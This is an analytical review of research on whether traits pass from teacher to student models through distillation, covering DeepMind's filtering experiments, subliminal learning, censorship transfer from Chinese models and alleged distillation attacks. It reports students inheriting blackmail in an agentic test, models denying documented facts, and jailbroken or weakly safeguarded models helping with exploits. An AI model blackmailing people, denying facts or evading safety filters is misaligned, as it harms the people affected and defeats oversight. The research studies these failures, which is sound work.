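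When it chose the prompts for exchange at random, date disbelief rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer of them. DeepMind then had an automatic rater select prompts for which either the Gemini answer or the Olmo answer had a certain feature:

| Feature of either answer | Prompts | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a role | 540 | 5.4% |
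| Mentions a date | 734 | 7.3% |
| Refuses | 210 | 2.1% |
| Refuses, within the safety dataset WildGuardMix | 89 | 0.9% |
| Mentions that it might be in a simulation | 2,327 | 23.3% |

For most of these groups it trained four students. Two learned from Gemini's answers everywhere outside the group, and two from Olmo's. Within the group, one student of each pair got the other teacher's answers, while for the other student the prompts were missing altogether. Together with the two unmixed students, that makes six cases. The results for date disbelief with the date prompts, and for blackmail with the role-play prompts, were roughly as follows:

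| Selected prompts | Gemini's answers elsewhere | Olmo's answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by Gemini | Trait present | Trait present |
| Deleted | Trait present | Trait absent |
| Answered from Olmo's data | Trait absent | Trait absent |

Gemini's answers to 540 role-play prompts were enough to produce blackmail in a student model that otherwise learned from R1 and QwQ. Conversely, replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts removed the behaviour from a student that still learned from Gemini on the other 9,460. Deleting the 540 prompts had no effect with either set of teachers. DeepMind had seen something similar when it filtered distress from Gemini's own SFT data.

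DeepMind describes these groups of prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the trait. "Sufficient" fits the table, but "necessary" is too strong, because the trait survives when Gemini's answers to the selected prompts are gone. What the student needs in order to lose the trait is somebody else's answers in their place. If $s$ is the trait score of a student that otherwise learns from Gemini, the effect of a swap splits into

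$$s_{\text{keep}} - s_{\text{swap}} = (s_{\text{keep}} - s_{\text{delete}}) + (s_{\text{delete}} - s_{\text{swap}}).$$

The first bracket, the effect of removing Gemini's answers, was close to zero. Nearly all of the total effect came from the second bracket, the effect of adding answers from a teacher without the trait.

#### Role-play as the route to blackmail

DeepMind thinks that Gemini tends to play along with scenarios, and that the student inherits both this tendency and the blackmail that comes with it. A model that treats the executive and his affair as fiction may blackmail him simply to continue the story.

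This is plausible, but role-play is only one of several sources of blackmail. Nearly all the other groups of prompts affected blackmail too, whereas none affected date disbelief more than expected for its size. Gemini's answers to the 89 WildGuardMix prompts, less than 1% of the data, noticeably raised blackmail in a student that otherwise learned from Olmo's data. Either many parts of Gemini's data encourage blackmail, as DeepMind suspects, or the measure is too noisy to show much about small groups.

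### What could carry a trait past the filter

DeepMind's seven initial hypotheses fall into a few kinds of explanation, two of which are easy to dismiss for date disbelief and blackmail. Gemini's pretraining cannot have fixed these traits, because some choices of teacher removed them. The mere presence of certain prompts cannot have caused them either, since the students trained on the Olmo prompts did not all behave alike.

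The distress could come from pretraining or post-training. After the same SFT, Gemini's base model showed more distress than Olmo's, which points to pretraining. But when Soligo and colleagues gave base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families the same partly written replies to continue, all three expressed distress at similar rates. From a neutral opening, the post-trained Gemma model produced strong distress in 6% of continuations, up from 2% for its base model, while the post-trained Qwen and Olmo models produced none. However, Gemma is a different model from Gemini, and the way a base model continues someone else's reply may not show how it would behave as an assistant.

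#### Subliminal learning

A filter that looks for a trait can't catch a signal unrelated to the trait's meaning. In the best-known experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher prompted to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on a shared starting point. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano influenced a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

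Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the condition, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Suppose the student has weights $\theta$, and the teacher is the same model after a small change, $\theta + \Delta$. On any prompt $x$, their outputs differ by about $J_x\Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ describes how the output responds to each weight. A student that takes one small step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by $\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$, with $\eta$ for the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

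$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is, whatever the prompt is about. If the two models start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons and the calculation no longer holds.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, have since found that a single vector added to a model's internal activity carries the trait in two open models. The same vector might not have that effect in a model that organises its internal activity differently, which would also help explain why traits rarely pass between model families this way.

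DeepMind counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. That may be slightly too quick, because *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature*, states the condition more loosely. It says the base models must be the same "or behaviourally matched", and two Gemini models from one company could conceivably qualify. The date prompts are better evidence against subliminal learning. If the signal were spread through all of Gemini's text, it would hardly matter which 734 answers DeepMind replaced. Replacing the ones that mentioned dates worked far better than replacing others, so the meaning of the text evidently mattered.

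#### An inferred persona

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* applies this to distillation, proposing that a student trained on an earlier model's answers learns to be the kind of entity that would give them. The student could then show traits that go with such a character even if no training example shows them.

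The three traits did not appear and disappear together, as they should have if the student had concluded that it was Gemini and taken on whatever the web pages in its pretraining data associate with Gemini. The student may instead infer a general character from the answers, perhaps one that treats unusual situations as hypothetical. Date disbelief rises smoothly with the share of Gemini answers, which DeepMind considers mild evidence for this second explanation, since each answer would make that character a little more likely.

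#### Mild examples

A simpler possibility is that the filter misses weak forms of the trait. An answer can treat its premise as hypothetical without mentioning a date, and thousands of such answers might together pass on the trait. This possibility also predicts a smooth rise.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) shows how much of a teacher can remain in training data after filtering. It compared filtered plans from a teacher with an unsafe bias to plans the base model wrote for the same prompts. The teacher's plans averaged 9 to 14 words and the base model's about 65, so a classifier that only counted words could separate the two sets perfectly. This difference doesn't prove that style carried the bias. The teacher's remaining plans were the less drastic ones, so a student that copied its visible choices should have become more cautious.

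DeepMind's data can't decide between an inferred character and mild examples. Both assume that answers outside the selected group push weakly towards the trait, and that is enough to explain the odd result on deletion. Let the selected prompts have weight $u$ and all the others weight $v$. Set $a$ and $b$ to 1 where Gemini answers, to −1 where the answers come from Olmo's data, and to 0 where the prompts are missing, and let the trait appear when

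$$ua + vb > 0.$$

With the invented values $u = 5$ and $v = 2$, keeping Gemini's answers everywhere gives 7, deleting the selected prompts gives 2, and replacing their answers with Olmo's gives −3. If the answers to all other prompts are Olmo's, the same three choices give 3, −2 and −7. The trait appears when the total is positive, which happens in exactly the three cases where DeepMind found it, and any $u$ larger than $v$ gives the same pattern. Deletion fails to remove the trait when the remaining answers are Gemini's, because they still push weakly towards it and nothing opposes them. The sketch makes the trait switch on abruptly, which is too crude because date disbelief changed gradually.

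### A replication in other model families

Few people can retrain Gemini, but Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind the steering-vector result, repeated part of the work with open-weight models. In *Hereditary Weights*, Conmy released 77 sets of weights from these experiments. For the distress experiment, generating the teacher's answers cost about $3, and a training run cost about $30.

He used 20,000 prompts sampled in the same proportions as Olmo 3's SFT data, and trained each student for one pass with LoRA. The teacher and student always came from different model families, so subliminal learning in its usual form was unlikely to explain any transfer. Besides distress and blackmail, he tested political censorship, which also survived filtering. He also tried to test date disbelief with 64 documents dated 2026, but found no sign of it in older Google models or even in Gemini 3 Flash,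 so the test was probably too weak.

#### Distress from Gemma to Qwen

The teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Before training, an automatic judge removed all 1,011 examples that scored 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still expressed more distress than a control student trained on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to the same kind of prompts. After repeated rejection, one student trained on the filtered data wrote "My mind is going around the drain." Most of its distress was much milder than Gemma's, with many replies scoring 1 or 2.

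Stricter filtering barely reduced distress. Conmy combined the judge's verdicts from several passes, which nearly doubled the number of discarded examples to 1,988. Average distress fell from 0.68 to 0.63, which is within the variation between training runs. Of the 977 newly discarded examples, 93% had never scored above 2, so the stricter filter was mostly removing borderline cases. If mild examples carry the trait, they must be milder than a judge can reliably detect.

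Gemma's students remained more distressed than the control when he divided the scores by reply length, so they weren't just complaining more because they wrote more. He also removed every answer that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names from the training data, and the resulting student no longer identified itself as Gemma but was just as distressed. This is good evidence against the version of the persona explanation in which a student recognises who it is supposed to be, but the student could still be inferring a character without a name.

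These results seem to contradict DeepMind's finding that distress depends little on the teacher. The choice of teacher may explain the difference. Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case. In tests by Soligo and colleagues, it produced incoherent breakdowns that even the Gemini models did not. DeepMind's students also started from Gemini's base model, which seems to cause some distress by itself, and that distress could have hidden a small effect of the teacher.

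#### Blackmail from Gemma to Nemotron

Gemma 4 31B resorts to blackmail in almost every run of the test when given an explicit goal of serving American interests. The student this time was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model that had already been through assistant training. An automatic rater flagged 844 of the 20,000 prompts (4.2%) as related to role-play.

| Nemotron's training | Blackmail rate |
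|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Role-play prompts answered by Qwen3.5-9B | 8.7% |

The second figure combines three training runs of 150 tests each, with rates ranging from 21% to 31%. The swap lowered the rate by 17.1 points overall. Removing Gemma's role-play answers raised it by 0.4 points, and adding Qwen's lowered it by 17.5.

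The last row makes it unlikely that the rise from 4.7% to 25.8% was only a side effect of fine-tuning. The student in that row was trained the same way, with 96% of the same text, but blackmailed a third as often. Its rate was still about four times Qwen3.5-9B's 2.0%, so either the rest of Gemma's answers or the training itself also had some effect.

#### The transfers that failed

Conmy had first tried to transfer the blackmail to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the model that had acquired Gemma's distress. It blackmailed in 0 to 1% of 90 runs per condition. The student did engage with the scenario, which is evidence against the explanation that a base model can't handle the task. In one run it set the emails about the affair aside as personal and sent a single message warning of the strategic consequences. Nemotron's student considered using the affair as leverage even in a run where it decided against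 blackmail. The same teacher and kind of prompts can therefore produce the trait in one student but not another, and nobody has yet identified why.

The third student, Llama-3.2-3B, was probably too small for this test. Without a proper tool for sending email, it wrote up to 80 messages in the names of all the characters. With a stricter format, 28 of 60 responses broke down into gibberish or stray formatting, and at most one run in 30 counted as blackmail. That figure doesn't show whether a more capable Llama model would have inherited the trait.

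Blackmail transferred between model families in one of three attempts, to a model that already did it occasionally. Distress transferred in a weaker form in the only pairing reported. The difference between deleting answers and replacing them is better supported, since it appeared in both Gemini and Nemotron with different teachers, prompt samples and replacement answers.

### Traits that a filter can remove

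Filtering does work when the examples that cause a trait form a distinct block. In one test on Olmo 3 7B, researchers mixed 6,000 ordinary conversations with 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice, a kind of training data that makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. An AI judge picked out 5,837 of the bad examples, and removing them lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero.

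The same methods mostly failed on Olmo's ordinary SFT data. The researchers looked for the examples that caused general habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples most suspected of causing a habit was generally no better than removing examples at random, and many of the habits appeared even in a student trained only on programming problems. The habits seem to come with any assistant training, perhaps because Olmo had already read assistant-style text before SFT. The main exception was refusal, which filtering could remove.

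Training directly against the trait can succeed where deletion fails. Soligo and colleagues collected calm replies from Gemma 3 27B by adding reassurance to its prompts, then paired 280 of its frustrated replies with calm ones to the same questions. After one pass of preference training on these pairs, the share of strongly distressed replies fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no loss in maths or reasoning. Like a swap, each pair gives the model a calm reply to learn in place of the frustrated one. The researchers still prefer to prevent the trait earlier in training, because removing the expression of distress from a more capable model might leave its cause in place.

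DeepMind similarly concludes that if developers can first give a teacher a desirable behaviour, for example through RL, later students should pick it up from its answers fairly easily. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes this research as part of a wider effort to change how Gemini itself is trained, partly because near-future Gemini models may help to build their successors.

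## Whether political censorship passes from teacher to student

Chinese developers train their models to refuse questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or to answer with the government's position. Companies elsewhere use these models as teachers, so it matters whether the students learn to do the same. One experiment found that this behavior transferred strongly through training data that hardly mentioned China. Two other studies found almost no transfer, but they used different students, data and tests.

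### Refusals, denials and omissions

A censored model can refuse a question, deny a fact or omit it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, score these behaviours separately. They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 topics, including Tibet, Falun Gong and Xinjiang, and had Qwen3-32B answer each five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for testing. A falsehood counted as less accurate than a refusal, so the set favours questions that Qwen tends to answer falsely.

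The correct answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, which answered each question 20 times. A fact counted if it appeared in at least three answers and Gemini 3 Flash confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. A judge model then decided whether each tested response was a refusal and, if it wasn't, whether it mentioned, omitted or contradicted each fact. When asked about Uyghur cemeteries in Xinjiang, Qwen3 once replied that reports of their destruction had no factual basis. Another time it described the removal of graves and cited Human Rights Watch, so it had the information.

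These are the results in percent:

| Model | Facts mentioned | Responses that contradict a fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9 | 36.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1 | 45.4 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.8 | 37.6 | 16.1 |

The updated R1 contradicts a documented fact more than twice as often as it refuses, so counting only refusals would miss most of its censorship. But a model can contradict fewer facts without being more honest, by saying less. This happened when the researchers had Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking continue the user's side of the conversation instead of answering. Contradictions fell from 45.4% to 14.9%, but the share of facts mentioned also fell, from 14.1% to 8.6%.

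### R1's censorship in its own students

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censors, leaving out any that three other models treated as harmful. R1 responds to these prompts with an empty reasoning trace, followed by a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and a refusal in the rest.

DeepSeek's six distilled students almost never reasoned first and then gave a refusal or stock statement. The rate ranged from 0.15% for the Llama-70B student to 0.30% for the Qwen-32B student, or 15 to 30 of 10,030 prompts. Most of the prompts that drew these responses were about Tiananmen Square. In one case the student introduced itself in its trace as DeepSeek-R1 and then declined to answer. Naseh and colleagues think a few censored answers may have slipped into the students' training data.

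Their count would miss a student that reasons about the question and then denies the facts in its own words. Casademunt and colleagues provide a partial check for the 70B student, which they considered using in their own study but dropped because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest this may be because Llama is not censored, but the Qwen students rarely gave stock answers either.

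The training data suggests a simpler explanation. A political slogan after an empty reasoning trace is unlikely to have passed DeepSeek's filter for correct answers. Many of the other samples drew on DeepSeek-V3, which censored only 13.4% of the same prompts. R1 may have acquired most of its censorship later in training, after the checkpoint that generated the students' traces.

A student can learn to censor from very few censored answers in its training data. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples plus some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 10 of these answers, the student censored 82% of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and with 30 it censored 95.5%. With 10 copies of one fixed refusal instead, it censored 98.5%. Maths and science scores changed little, but the censorship spread to other sensitive subjects, and the student skipped its reasoning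 more often on ordinary science questions. Qwen comes from a Chinese developer, so the student may already have tended to censor, and a Llama model might need more examples.

### Llama trained on Qwen's answers to general prompts

Arthur Conmy tested whether censorship could spread through data that contained almost nothing about China. The teacher model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave false answers about 44% of the time on the questions from Casademunt and colleagues. He used the base version of Llama-3.2-3B as the student because Qwen's base model was already somewhat censored.

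Qwen answered 20,000 general prompts, and Conmy removed the four examples that a classifier flagged as sensitive for China. In further runs, he added 660 prompts about China, answered either by Qwen or by Gemma 3 27B, which is much more honest on the subject.

| Llama's training data | Documented facts denied |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| General prompts answered by Qwen, flagged examples removed | about 35% |
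| General prompts, plus 660 about China answered by Qwen | 48% |
| General prompts, plus 660 about China answered by Gemma | about 5% |

The extra prompts made up 3% of the data, but the choice of model to answer them largely determined the result. As with Gemini's traits, supplying another teacher's answers worked and deleting examples did not. Conmy describes the score as the share of documented facts that the student denies. The names of his chart files suggest it may instead be the share of responses that deny at least one fact, which would make the censorship less thorough than his description implies.

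The rise from 1% to 35% probably overstates Qwen's influence. An untrained base model may write little that a judge could check, which would keep its denial rate low regardless of what it had learned about China. A student with 3 billion weights will also get facts wrong out of ignorance once it starts answering in full. A fair test would compare Qwen's student with a Llama student trained on an honest teacher's answers to the same 20,000 prompts. The student trained on Gemma's 660 answers can't serve as that comparison, because those answers taught it about China directly.

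A smaller experiment comes closer to that comparison. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned their two Qwen3 models on up to 5,000 Alpaca examples. The students became more truthful about China when trained on the original answers, which came from an OpenAI model, but not when trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's answers to the same questions. According to the paper's main text, the DeepSeek-trained students became less honest, but according to its appendix, their honesty stayed about the same. This contrast between teachers is evidence that ordinary chat answers can affect censorship, but it is based on the 10 tuning questions, and the two sets of answers may also differ in length and style.

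#### General political content

The classifier in Conmy's experiment looked for content about China, so it would not have caught an answer about protest or press freedom in another country. Conmy mentions that follow-up work by Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente points to general political content as a possible cause. If Qwen tends to side with the authorities in answers about other countries, a student could learn this as a general habit and apply it to China.

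That would fit the mild-examples explanation of Gemini's traits better than it fits subliminal learning. Removing all political prompts and retraining would test this. The follow-up results were still preliminary when Conmy described them.

### CTGT's test with financial training

In July 2026, the company CTGT reported that censorship had not passed from DeepSeek V4 Flash to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its founder described the work on Hacker News (cgorlla, in *Show HN*). CTGT wanted to improve the student's financial reasoning and then check whether the student had also picked up its teacher's treatment of political questions.

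The test used 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about something comparable elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four language models scored how fully and accurately each response dealt with the facts, and their scores correlated at 0.948 with 96 human scores. The test measures censorship by how much worse a model does on the prompts about China. This design has an advantage over Conmy's because a student that is merely ignorant or cautious should do badly on both prompts in a pair.

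CTGT also trained a control student in the same way, but with GPT-OSS-120B's own hints instead of DeepSeek's. Penligent's *AI Model Distillation Safety*, an article from a security company, reproduces the main results:

| Model | Gap between Chinese and comparison prompts, in points |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.43 |
| Student with its own hints | 0.26 |
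| Student with DeepSeek's hints | −1.39 |

The transfer ratio that König and colleagues used for weakened refusal, where 1 means full transfer, is

$$\tau = \frac{-1.39 - 0.26}{45.45 - 0.43} \approx -0.04.$$

This is effectively zero. For Conmy's student, with the untrained Llama standing in for a control, the ratio is $(35-1)/(44-1) \approx 0.79$.

#### How small an effect the test could detect

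cgorlla puts the teacher's gap at about seven standard deviations from chance, which implies that one standard deviation is about 6.5 points. If the students' gaps were equally uncertain, the difference between the two students would have a standard error of

$$6.5 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 9.2 \text{ points},$$

and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −20 to +16. A transfer as strong as Conmy's would have added about 36 points, so the test could hardly have missed it. On this rough calculation, though, it couldn't rule out a student that had taken on a third of its teacher's gap. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since both students did well on most prompts and their scores should therefore vary less than DeepSeek's.

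According to cgorlla, every student ended within one point of its starting model, but in the figures above, the student with DeepSeek's hints ended 1.8 points below. Both differences are far smaller than the likely noise.

#### What DeepSeek contributed to the training

The larger problem is that the student learned very little from DeepSeek. When GPT-OSS-120B made a mistake on a financial problem, the teacher wrote a short hint at that point and the student continued from there. Penligent explains that the training loss covered only about 100 tokens of the student's own continuation. There were 176 of these examples, or around 17,600 tokens if each is counted once. CTGT also kept 181 completions for SFT. None of the data contained anything sensitive about China.

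A student that trains on its own continuations has little opportunity to learn its teacher's phrasing or opinions. DeepSeek's hints also added little to the student's ability, since it reached similar scores in finance with its own hints. Because DeepSeek had so little influence even on finance, the subject it was teaching, it was unlikely to change how the student discussed Tiananmen Square.

Readers on Hacker News objected that training on financial problems could never have passed on political censorship. cgorlla replied that CTGT had expected the result but wanted data to support it, and that most companies distil for narrow tasks like this one. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but not of the post title's broad claim that distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship.

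CTGT also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells distilled models to businesses, and financial firms have hesitated to use anything based on Chinese models, partly because they fear inherited censorship. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the models CTGT currently sells do not use Chinese ones, and that the company has discussed its findings with US officials. CTGT has released its prompts and code, so others can check the test. The article's headline goes beyond the experiment, which did not undo any censorship because GPT-OSS-120B was never censored in this way.

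### Which differences could explain the conflict

| Experiment | Student before training | Prompts | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's students | Five models without assistant training and one assistant | Mostly maths, code and science | 800,000 whole answers | Almost no stock answers or refusals |
| Conmy | Base model | General | 20,000 whole answers | Frequent denials |
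| Casademunt and colleagues | Assistants, already censored | General | Up to 5,000 whole answers | Honesty unchanged or lower |
| CTGT | Assistant, not censored | Finance | 176 short passages by the student | No detectable change |

The student's starting point may matter. Conmy's Llama had no assistant training, so it learned how to answer questions in general, including political ones, from Qwen's answers. GPT-OSS-120B already had its own way of answering them. But five of DeepSeek's students also lacked assistant training, and they learned from 40 times as many answers as Conmy's student without showing R1's usual censorship. Nemotron's blackmail also showed that a finished assistant can still pick up behavior from its teacher.

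Conmy's experiment and CTGT's differ more in the amount of training. Gemma's answers to a similar set of 20,000 prompts came to about 18 million tokens. If Qwen's answers were about as long, Conmy's student trained on roughly 1,000 times as much text as CTGT's short passages contained, and a different model had written all of it.

The breadth of the prompts is the most promising explanation, because it could also account for DeepSeek's students. A teacher has few chances to express a political attitude when answering financial, maths and code problems, but many when answering 20,000 general prompts. This would fit the suggestion about general political content. The comparison with DeepSeek's students is imperfect, though, because the count in *R1dacted* would have missed most of the denials that Conmy measured.

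Naseh and colleagues tested the distilled students only in English, so they could also have missed some transfer. Conmy found that another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, was fairly honest in English but much more censored in Mandarin, and a student could conceivably inherit this difference.

No experiment has yet varied the breadth and quantity of the training data separately. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's full answers to general prompts would show whether a large, finished assistant picks up censorship when the data offers more opportunity for transfer. Running CTGT's paired questions on Conmy's Llama student would help separate censorship from ignorance. CTGT plans to try a Chinese student such as Qwen next, which would test whether a related starting model makes transfer easier. If the training data remains financial, that experiment won't test the effect of broader prompts.

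## Safeguards in models said to be distilled from Claude and ChatGPT

While Western companies worried about picking up censorship from Chinese teacher models, US developers accused Chinese companies of training on Claude and ChatGPT without permission. They also claimed that a model built this way gains its teacher's abilities without comparable safeguards. That claim needs separate evidence, because proof that a company collected Claude's answers wouldn't show what its model learned from them.

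### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets | What Anthropic says links the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
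| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer vision | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted MiniMax's product roadmap |

Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, but its post describes the records without reproducing them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

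*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a further accusation, made in June, against operators linked to Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity up to August, and according to ThePrint, the company put the number of Chinese labs involved at seven, including Xiaomi.

OpenAI has published less. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models. In September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by late July. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company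 gave no technical evidence for this link and cited security reasons for not saying more. OpenAI also didn't know whether all the activity was connected.

The US government has gone further than either company. In July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Two months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

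The advisory states that DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after the period the advisory gives and long after the original R1. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but much of the list can't have been used to train the R1 released in January 2025. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so Moonshot didn't need a fraudulent account to distill it.

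### Replies and doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but his article contains no reply.

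Some independent researchers also doubted the charge against Kimi K3, citing a lack of evidence, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Some also drew attention to the model's technical innovations, but these don't disprove the charge, since a company can improve its architecture and still train on another model's answers.

The accusers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have an interest in the outcome. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes both as strong advocates of the government's investigation, and Anthropic uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. But they also hold the account records, so nobody else could have made the case in detail.

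Nathan Lambert, who works on the Olmo models, argues in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that training on closed models' answers is common and falls in a grey area. He says that Olmo's teacher models include closed ones, and that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese models. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described the alleged conduct as a breach of terms of service, meaning a breach of contract.

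Breaching a contract to get a teacher's answers matters legally, but it doesn't change what the student learns from them. The SFT loss is the same whether the developer paid for the answers, got them through a fraudulent account or downloaded them from a public dataset. If distillation itself weakened safeguards, Olmo and Nemotron should therefore show the effect too.

### Three versions of the safety claim

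In February, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, which is a prediction about the effect of distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) states that companies have released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This later claim is about what developers released, so it could be true even if distillation had no effect on refusal.

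The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, warns that malicious actors could copy a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

Some safeguards are habits that a model learned in training, such as refusing to help with a weapon. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers that block requests or answers and staff who close suspicious accounts. A student model can learn only the first kind from its teacher's text. Its developer has to build the second kind, and those protections disappear when someone downloads open weights and runs the model privately. Some of the safety gap between Claude and an open-weight student would therefore exist even if the student had copied Claude's refusals perfectly.

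The word "retain" is also misleading. A Chinese developer usually starts from its own base model, which never had Claude's safeguards, so distillation can fail to add them but can't remove them.

### Safety tests of the accused models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has evaluated several of the accused companies' models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, which supports the part of the claim about ability.

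The clearest figures on safety come from CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, in which testers combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreaking technique. R1-0528, the updated R1, responded to 94% of the requests, while the US reference models responded to 8%. This isn't a comparison between a student and its teachers, because the US models included GPT-5, which came out more than two months after R1-0528 and so can't have been used to train it.

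Later results are more mixed. Anthropic accuses Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, of distilling US models' cyber abilities. The September advisory alleges that the company, also known as Z.AI, had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 alone by mid-2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US reference models and would help an agent develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. But it also seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. If the allegations are true, that resistance suggests that large-scale distillation doesn't reliably produce weak safeguards.

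In preliminary joint tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. It was also more capable than GLM-5.2 on the same tests. These results fit Anthropic's October wording well: a capable model whose developer had not given it strong protections in cybersecurity. The tests weren't designed to find out why the safeguards failed.

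### Why weak refusal doesn't identify the cause

Let $r_T$ be the share of harmful requests that the alleged teacher refuses and $r_S$ the share that the accused model refuses. Let $r_0$ be the share that the same model would refuse if its developer had left out the teacher's answers and kept everything else. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

$$r_T - r_S = (r_T - r_0) + (r_0 - r_S).$$

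Only the second bracket measures the effect of distillation. If 94% and 8% were the compliance rates of a real student and its teacher, the gap in refusal would be $92 - 6 = 86$ points. Distillation would account for none of that gap if $r_0$ were 6%, and for nearly all of it if $r_0$ were 90%. If $r_0$ were 2%, distillation would have made the student slightly safer. Only the developer could train the model needed to measure $r_0$.

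As CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out, developers can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Anthropic says the three companies concentrated on coding, agents and tool use, where Claude would have had little reason to refuse. Millions of such answers would give a student model few examples of refusal, even if its teacher refuses every dangerous request.

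Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. The aim was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek deliberately used Claude to teach censorship, although Claude itself is not censored on those subjects. A student model may therefore learn behavior from Claude that differs greatly from how Claude normally behaves.

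Some of the exchanges may not have been used as example answers for a student model to imitate. According to Anthropic, the companies also used Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used it to grade answers. A student model trained on grades learns from its own attempts, so its training text doesn't include Claude's wording, including its refusals.

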